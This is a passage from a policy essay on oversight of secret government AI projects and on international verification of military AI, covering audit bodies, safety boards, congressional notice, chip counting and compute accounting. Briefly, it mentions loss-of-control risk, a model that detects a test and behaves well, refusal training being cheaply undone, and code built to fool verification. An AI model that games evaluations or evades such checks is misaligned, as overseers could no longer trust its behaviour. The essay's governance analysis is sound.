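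SIGAR had even less power over what agencies did with its findings. Agencies carried out 73% of its nearly 1,500 recommendations, but the Pentagon carried out only 59% of those it received. In 2020 SIGAR found that the Pentagon had taken an average of 30 months to close the recommendations it had dealt with. Over 11 years, SIGAR issued several reports on American payments for Afghan "ghost soldiers", who did not exist. The Pentagon continued to disregard its recommendations and overpaid by more than $500 million.

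SIGAR was more effective when Congress acted on its findings. In January 2019, SIGAR reported that the Afghan air force would not be able to operate the 159 Black Hawk helicopters the Pentagon planned to buy. A Senate subcommittee recommended cutting $463 million from the budget, and the Pentagon reduced the order to 53. An AI auditor would also need the support of a committee willing to withhold money or a board willing to refuse approval.

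Auditing also could not rescue the failing policy in Afghanistan. Gene Aloise, acting head of the Office of the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), said its quarterly reports had shown more and more districts falling to the Taliban. Defense One's *The $148 billion failure* (2025) describes SIGAR's warnings as largely unheeded. Aloise recommended SIGAR's founding law as a model for future watchdogs but doubted that Congress would pass another like it. SIGAR closed on 31 January 2026.

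Hastings-Woodhouse proposes placing auditors inside the project, which would sacrifice SIGAR's main advantage, its independence from the agencies it audited. At Edgewood, the Army's inspector general waited for his superiors to order an investigation. An inspector general on SIGAR's model could have started years earlier, although he could not have suspended the experiments.

### A number for the risk

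The separate risk team is the least developed of Hastings-Woodhouse's ideas. A 1983 National Research Council report on hazards such as toxic chemicals advised governments to distinguish estimating a risk from deciding what to do about it. It did not recommend separate staff for the two tasks, because the two groups might stop talking to each other. Hastings-Woodhouse wants separate staff anyway, because people racing a rival may persuade themselves that the danger is small.

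At Dugway, people with no responsibility for shipping anthrax might have asked what a 5% test could miss, which can be calculated with school mathematics. But Hastings-Woodhouse admits that there is no established method for calculating the chance that a new model will escape control. Suppose the board will accept a risk of one in 10,000, and the team says the risk is somewhere between one in a million and one in 50. It would be useful for the board to learn that nobody knows the risk, but it would still have to decide. Under her rule that the engineers must prove safety, the board would have to refuse. She accepts this and expects the project would have to pause.

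### Auditors and Congress

Other proposals rely more on institutions that already exist. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), which covers government use of AI in general, recommends auditors inside each agency, outside checks by GAO and inspectors general, and a central office to review the systems with the greatest impact. It warns that internal auditors may share the blind spots of the teams they review. Stix and colleagues want AI companies to set up an oversight board for models they use internally, and to give safety information about those models to cleared staff and relevant government agencies. If a company then adapted a model for an intelligence agency, cleared auditors could compare the two versions, but they would need the right to see both. Neither proposal explains how they would get that access for a secret program.

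In *Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?* (2023), the legal scholar Ashley Deeks proposed that Congress use the covert action law as a model for regulating high-risk uses of AI. According to Carnegie Mellon University, she has since suggested that the president should have to sign off on such uses. A signature would make it harder for officials to say later that nobody had given the order, as happened with the CIA's toxins, but the president could still sign without knowing whether the tests were any good.

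*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on offensive cyber weapons that can act without a person approving each attack. The paper proposes requiring the government to notify a legislative committee within 72 hours of authorising one. The notice would confirm that officials had reviewed the decision, and describe the targets and the foreseeable harm to others. Because officials can easily write a reassuring notice, the committee could also question the reviewers in private.

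American law already requires the Pentagon to tell Congress within 48 hours about a sensitive military operation, such as a raid to kill or capture a particular person. It must also report its riskier offensive cyber operations within 48 hours of the operation, not of the decision to authorise it. Other offensive cyber operations may appear only in a quarterly briefing. Malik and colleagues propose amending the quarterly rule to require a separate notice for each autonomous weapon.

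Malik and colleagues examined oversight bodies in six democracies and found that at most one, the pair of American intelligence committees, could lawfully receive such a notice today, and only for operations under intelligence law. The British committee may look at an operation only if it and the prime minister agree that the operation is over. Australia's cannot review particular operations. Canada has a better rule. A minister can block a review of current activity but must give reasons, and the block ends when the activity does. Malik and colleagues would add a duty to hand over the record at the start, so that it could not disappear in the meantime.

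That would have helped with Edgewood's missing contracts. But a notice about using a weapon would come too late for accidents during training or testing. Malik and colleagues also know of no direct test of whether questioning the reviewers would keep officials honest.

### Delay and a rival's progress

Defense Secretary Hegseth's argument that moving too slowly is the greater risk is strongest against the board. If a rival's AI kept to METR's trend while the project paused, the tasks it could complete would become about 21% longer in one month and more than four times as long in eight months, the time USAMRIID took to reopen fully. A government that thought it was losing a race would be tempted to overrule or abolish the board.

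Most of these checks would cause little delay. The notice that Malik and colleagues propose can arrive after the decision, an unjustified halt might waste an hour, and auditors can work alongside the engineers. Only the board's checkpoints could hold up the project for months. That pause would be worthwhile if the model were dangerous, because finishing first doesn't help a country that loses control of its own system.

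Governments also misjudge their rivals. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed the bomb's hasty development on wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress. She proposes that people outside the government's own AI teams track foreign AI, since they would have less reason to exaggerate. This is a sensible precaution, but the board would still face its hardest decision if a rival really were ahead.

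Some critics think that internal oversight would not remove the main dangers. Barnett and Scher (2025) argue in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that a US project racing for global dominance would carry a high risk of losing control of AI, of war and of an authoritarian seizure of power. They prefer an international halt. A safety board could reduce the risk of losing control, but it could not control whether a frightened rival attacked.

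### Leaks

Each additional overseer might reveal a secret, and someone who leaks a model's files gives away the whole model. This risk is a good reason to have overseers work on site and take nothing home, but a weaker reason to exclude them. The notice that Malik and colleagues propose leaves out the underlying evidence, and a board of five with a small cleared staff would add few people to a project employing hundreds or thousands.

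Agencies also use secrecy to avoid embarrassment. POGO's *SIGAR and USAID Clash Over Access to Afghan Assessments* gives SIGAR's account of how USAID censored documents before sending them to Congress. SIGAR agreed with removing names and details of physical security, but USAID had also blacked out findings that some Afghan ministries had no proper control over their cash. SIGAR knew this only because it had the originals. An overseer of a secret AI project would need the same right to see uncensored documents, even if the public never could.

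### Too few experts

Few people understand both AI and auditing, and a national project might already have hired most of the best researchers. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk, so a strong publication record would not be enough to qualify someone for the board. She suggests recruiting from independent groups such as METR and from military test organisations. The law on the nuclear safety board requires members to be "respected experts", and the National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of suitable people. The same arrangement could work for AI.

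A few good appointments would not be enough if AI began doing much of the research. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a project running 30 times faster could need 30 times as many hours of review. She proposes limiting how much AI can speed up the work, which again raises the objection about delay. The Pentagon's AI office is understaffed and could not keep up even at today's speed.

### Capture and dismissal

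Overseers who spend years inside a project may come to share its aims, particularly if they hope to work there later. Outside appointments and separate funding reduce this danger, and the nuclear safety board shows that an oversight body can stay critical. *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty 2025) reports that in October 2025 the board found the Energy Department was putting new capabilities at the Los Alamos plutonium plant ahead of safety repairs. But independence brings its own problems. GAO describes reviews in 2018 that attributed the board's poor performance mainly to a "divisive and dysfunctional relationship" among its members.

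A president can disable a board without dismissing anyone, by leaving seats vacant. The nuclear safety board needs three members for a quorum. It fell to two when its chair retired in January 2025 and to one when another member's term ended that October. The Spokesman-Review reported that after a year without a quorum, the board would lose the power to make formal recommendations and could do little more than give informal advice. The Supreme Court's 2026 ruling on independent agencies would support a president who did want to dismiss members.

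Hastings-Woodhouse's voting rule offers some protection, because without a working board nobody could approve the next model. The president would have to fill the seats or ask Congress to change the law. He could fill them with friends, but if Congress required confirmation, the Senate could question them first. Congress could also let members stay until their successors arrive, though a recent law mostly forbids this on the nuclear safety board. GAO is safer from the president, since by statute only Congress can remove its head, but it has no power to stop a training run.

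## What states could disclose to one another about military AI

A safety board inside an American AI project might satisfy Congress, but it would not reassure China, which could neither read the board's findings nor choose its members. To reassure each other, governments have to disclose something. They can exchange unverified information as a confidence-building measure, or agree on limits and let others check that they comply.

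Fujimoto and Benz suspect that it is too early for governments to agree on limits to military AI, because they are still deciding what they want from the technology. They think confidence-building measures are a more realistic start, and cite a 2020 proposal by Horowitz and colleagues that the leading AI countries use these measures to be more open about military research.

### What a government could declare

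*Pathways to Action* (REAIM, 2026), the latest outcome document from a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, suggests that governments share their policies, oversight arrangements and methods of assessing risk. It also suggests contacts for use in a crisis, and visits to facilities "where feasible and consistent with national security". All of these measures are voluntary. The document also recommends incident reporting, but only within each country.

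Some declarations would be much easier to check than others.

| What a government declares | What others could learn | How they might check it |
|---|---|---|
| Policies and oversight | Which rules apply and who enforces them | Read the rules and ask staff about practice |
| Testing standards | How much evidence a system needs before use | Watch a test or run an agreed one |
| Serious incidents | Faults their own systems might share | Compare with what outsiders saw, if anything |
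| Large computing sites | Where the government could train large models | Visit, count chips and measure power use |
| Limits on use | What the government promises not to do | Question staff, since the equipment may look the same |

Limits on use are hard even to define. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) points out that some attack drones can switch between waiting for a person's approval and acting on their own. An inspector could examine such a drone and still not know how its owner would use it in a war. Governments also disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon. Critics say the American definition could include naval mines, while another influential definition excludes most systems now in use.

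Incident reports and crisis contacts may be more useful in the short term. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a border patrol system that mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire. Its owner could call the other government and explain that nobody had ordered the shooting. The explanation would be easier to believe if the owner had reported similar faults before.

### The argument for restraint

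*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) explains why even the leading country might want to reassure its rivals. If the United States seemed likely to build AI that outperforms people at most intellectual tasks well before anyone else did, other governments might fear that Washington would use it to threaten their survival, and might attack first. AI may never give one country that much power, but the fear that it will could be enough to start a war. The United States would therefore be safer if its rivals believed it would not exploit its lead.

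A promise would not be enough, because an aggressive government would make the same promise while it waited to become stronger. Leaders also change, and great power might change their intentions. An expensive gesture of goodwill would not help much either. If dominating a rival is worth 100 to an aggressive government and the gesture costs 10, the government would spend the 10 to be left alone until it was ready. But if it had deposited assets worth 150 that it would lose only by breaking its promise, aggression would leave it worse off. Patell and Guest consider such deposits among the more promising options, though the deposits have little precedent and the gains from dominance could exceed any deposit.

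The United States could also try to build AI that was unable or unwilling to help it dominate others. Rivals would then have to believe that the models they knew about had these limits and that no other powerful models existed. Both claims are hard to verify. Anyone with a model's files can cheaply undo much of the training that makes it refuse requests, and ruling out hidden models might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the country.

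Patell and Guest are more hopeful about ordinary conditions, in which rivals are unsure whether such power is possible, whether the United States will get it, and how the United States would use it. Disclosure then only has to make rivals less afraid. This is the most persuasive part of the argument, because it means modest disclosures could help even if they proved little.

### Counting chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that inspectors check whether declared computers did what their owner says and whether the owner has any undeclared ones. The paper considers only work that uses thousands of AI chips for months, so its methods might detect a large training run but would miss a small targeting model for a drone.

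The simplest method needs no new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that governments declare their data centres and let inspectors visit, count the chips and install cameras to ensure that none leave. Secret data centres may be hard to find, so inspectors would also track chips from the factory, which is feasible because the supply chain is narrow. The count would still be wrong if chips were smuggled.

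Nuclear inspectors already use round-the-clock surveillance. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites this as a precedent for inspecting AI chips, which is still only a proposal. The treaty would also require owners to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify.

### Accounting for training runs

A chip count does not show what the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart therefore describe "compute accounting", which would work roughly like this:

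1. The data centre records every job its chips run.
2. Inspectors repeat parts of some jobs on computers that both sides trust, and check that the results match the records.
3. They add up the chip-hours that the verified jobs used.
4. They subtract this from the total hours available, and see whether enough remain for a forbidden training run.

A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If inspectors can account for 6.9 million, 300,000 remain unexplained. A forbidden training run that needed 5 million could not have taken place there that month, but 17 such sites could have completed it together. The more easily developers can spread training across sites, the less an inspector can conclude from any one of them.

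Compute accounting is also still a proposal. Baker and colleagues say someone would have to build the trusted computers and find ways to detect code written to fool the repeat test.

Another idea is to limit the connections between groups of chips. The chips in a group of 128 could exchange data freely with one another, but the group could send out only enough data to answer users' questions, far less than it would need to help train a large model with other groups. Inspectors would need to see the equipment but not the code. Scher and Thiergart thought this would require only minor changes to existing technology.

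### Checks in the hardware

Chips could also prove roughly where they are by answering signals from servers in known places. If a chip answered within 10 milliseconds, it could be no more than 1,500 kilometres from the server, because signals cannot travel faster than light. The chip would sign its answer with a secret key, so a government that extracted the key could make another computer answer in the chip's place.

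Chips could also log their work for inspectors. Some of the necessary security features are already common because they protect customers against hackers. But under an arms agreement, these features would have to withstand a government that had the chips in its own building and plenty of time to tamper with them.

A separate device could instead monitor the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared job. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version of this device in less than two years. Patell and Guest later cited a 2025 estimate that the technology might still need "several years". Baker and colleagues expect states could get around both built-in and attached devices until researchers make substantial progress.

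### Asking the staff

Interviews and whistleblower programs need the least preparation, and both have precedents. Inspectors could question engineers separately about a large training run and look for contradictions. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs ready to use, but doubt they would work well if only a few loyal people knew about a violation. Compartmentation is meant to limit how many people know. In Russia, David Kelly's teams got much of their best information from defectors, and no agreement could have guaranteed that anyone would defect.

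### Testing a model without seeing it

A government might want to test whether a rival's model helps people make weapons of mass destruction. The owner would not hand over the model, and the tester might not want to reveal the questions. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the test in a protected environment on the chip. This environment would run only software both sides have approved and show neither side the other's data. It would also have to confirm that the tested model was the one its owner actually used.

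Nvidia's chips already support a version of this, but Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not resist a well-resourced state. The method resembles the blinded instruments that chemical weapons inspectors carry, and it too would detect only what both sides had agreed to look for. A model might also detect the test and behave well because of it.

### Where diplomacy stands

The most prominent American attempt to set common standards, the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, has stalled. The Biden administration released it in February 2023, on the last day of the first REAIM summit, according to Perry World House's *UNIDIR AI Policies for Defense and Security* (2026). It calls for armed forces to follow international law and keep a responsible human chain of command. Forty-seven states had endorsed it by late 2023, according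 to Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*, but CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) describes it as "not a binding treaty".

The endorsing states met and set up working groups, but the process stopped after the US administration changed in 2025, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. That October the United States voted against a UN resolution on military AI that it had previously supported, saying the resolution risked centralised global control over the technology and American forces.

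REAIM has lost support too. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, about a third of the countries attending signed *Pathways to Action*, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). Some delegates blamed uncertainty about relations between the United States and Europe. More than 60 countries had endorsed the previous summit's document, and RSIS (2026) noted that *Pathways to Action* was the first summit document that neither the United States nor China supported. The list of signatories in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Foreign Ministry, has since grown to 45 countries, including Britain, France and Germany, but not Russia.

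A Chinese analyst quoted in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* said Beijing found terms such as "responsible use" too vague and feared the rules would entrench Western dominance. It is unclear whether there will be another summit. CFR's *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* asks whether middle powers will continue confidence-building measures if the great powers lose interest. Middle powers could still set up reporting channels among themselves, but these would cover few of the most powerful systems.

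Talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties. The talks include the major powers, but any one country can block a decision. On 21 November 2026 the parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

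The choice of the verb "elaborate" was deliberate. Løvold (2026) writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that the draft said "negotiate" until the early hours of the last day, when "elaborate" replaced it and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" was removed. Løvold, who works for a group that wants a treaty, blames both countries but attributes the final objections to Russia. Even a binding agreement on weapons might not cover the models that agencies use for intelligence analysis or hacking.

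A summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, which closed on 23 November, covered AI more broadly. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), participants urged support for an international initiative to keep the most advanced models under human control. They also proposed regional pools of AI chips to give countries a basic level of computing power. The summit's Bridgetown Call to Action asked governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South.

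At the close of the summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. He also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he told the Security Council the next day that countries should agree on common ways to evaluate and verify risks. These are only requests, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December.

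International humanitarian law still binds armed forces that use AI, but none of the new texts legally requires states to declare a military AI system or admit an inspector.

### Why rivals might declare little

Sceptics can point out that the countries with the most to declare are staying out. Governments do not want to help rivals catch up in AI or reveal that they are behind themselves. An exact list of computing sites could also serve as a list of targets. Barnett and Scher describe a possible future in which countries hold back each other's AI by threatening sabotage, which would require them to know what their rivals were building.

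Verification could do more damage than declarations. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that careless verification could expose models, data and code. Some hardware could also give outsiders control. The 2025 draft treaty would let an international council remotely disable chips if it could not verify compliance, and a military is very unlikely to rely on computers that foreigners could turn off during a war. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action, but that would not help a country whose rivals all agreed.

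The objection that disclosure would expose secrets is much weaker for simple counts. The number of chips in a building reveals how much computing a country can do there, but not how its models work. Sceptics are right, however, that a count cannot rule out hidden sites or show that the declared models are safe.

### What the weapons treaties suggest

The Soviet declaration of 1987 named real laboratories without revealing what happened inside them. An unverified AI declaration would probably be useful in the same limited way. Other governments could learn from it where the large sites were and whom to call after an accident, and they could compare it with intelligence reports. It would provide almost no evidence that a state had no secret program.

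Omissions can also do harm, as the United States found when a newspaper revealed biodefence projects missing from its declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention. A short declaration that governments complete in full may be better than an ambitious one with gaps, especially since members of the convention often filed nothing.

Inspecting chips would be more feasible than inspecting models. Inspectors could count chips much as they counted stocks of nerve agent, but a state could evade an inspection of its models by hiding a single copy.

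Even a chip inspectorate would need trained permanent staff, agreed methods and steady funding. It would also need the right to visit undeclared sites and members willing to use that right. The chemical treaty includes such a right, but its members have been unwilling to use it. No single country should be able to block an inspection, unlike in the autonomous weapons talks, where any country can block a decision.

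The definition of a site would matter as much as it did during the visits to Russia. Armed forces may run their models in a company's data centre alongside commercial work. If an agreement covered only computers that a defence ministry owned, the ministry could avoid inspection by renting computers instead.
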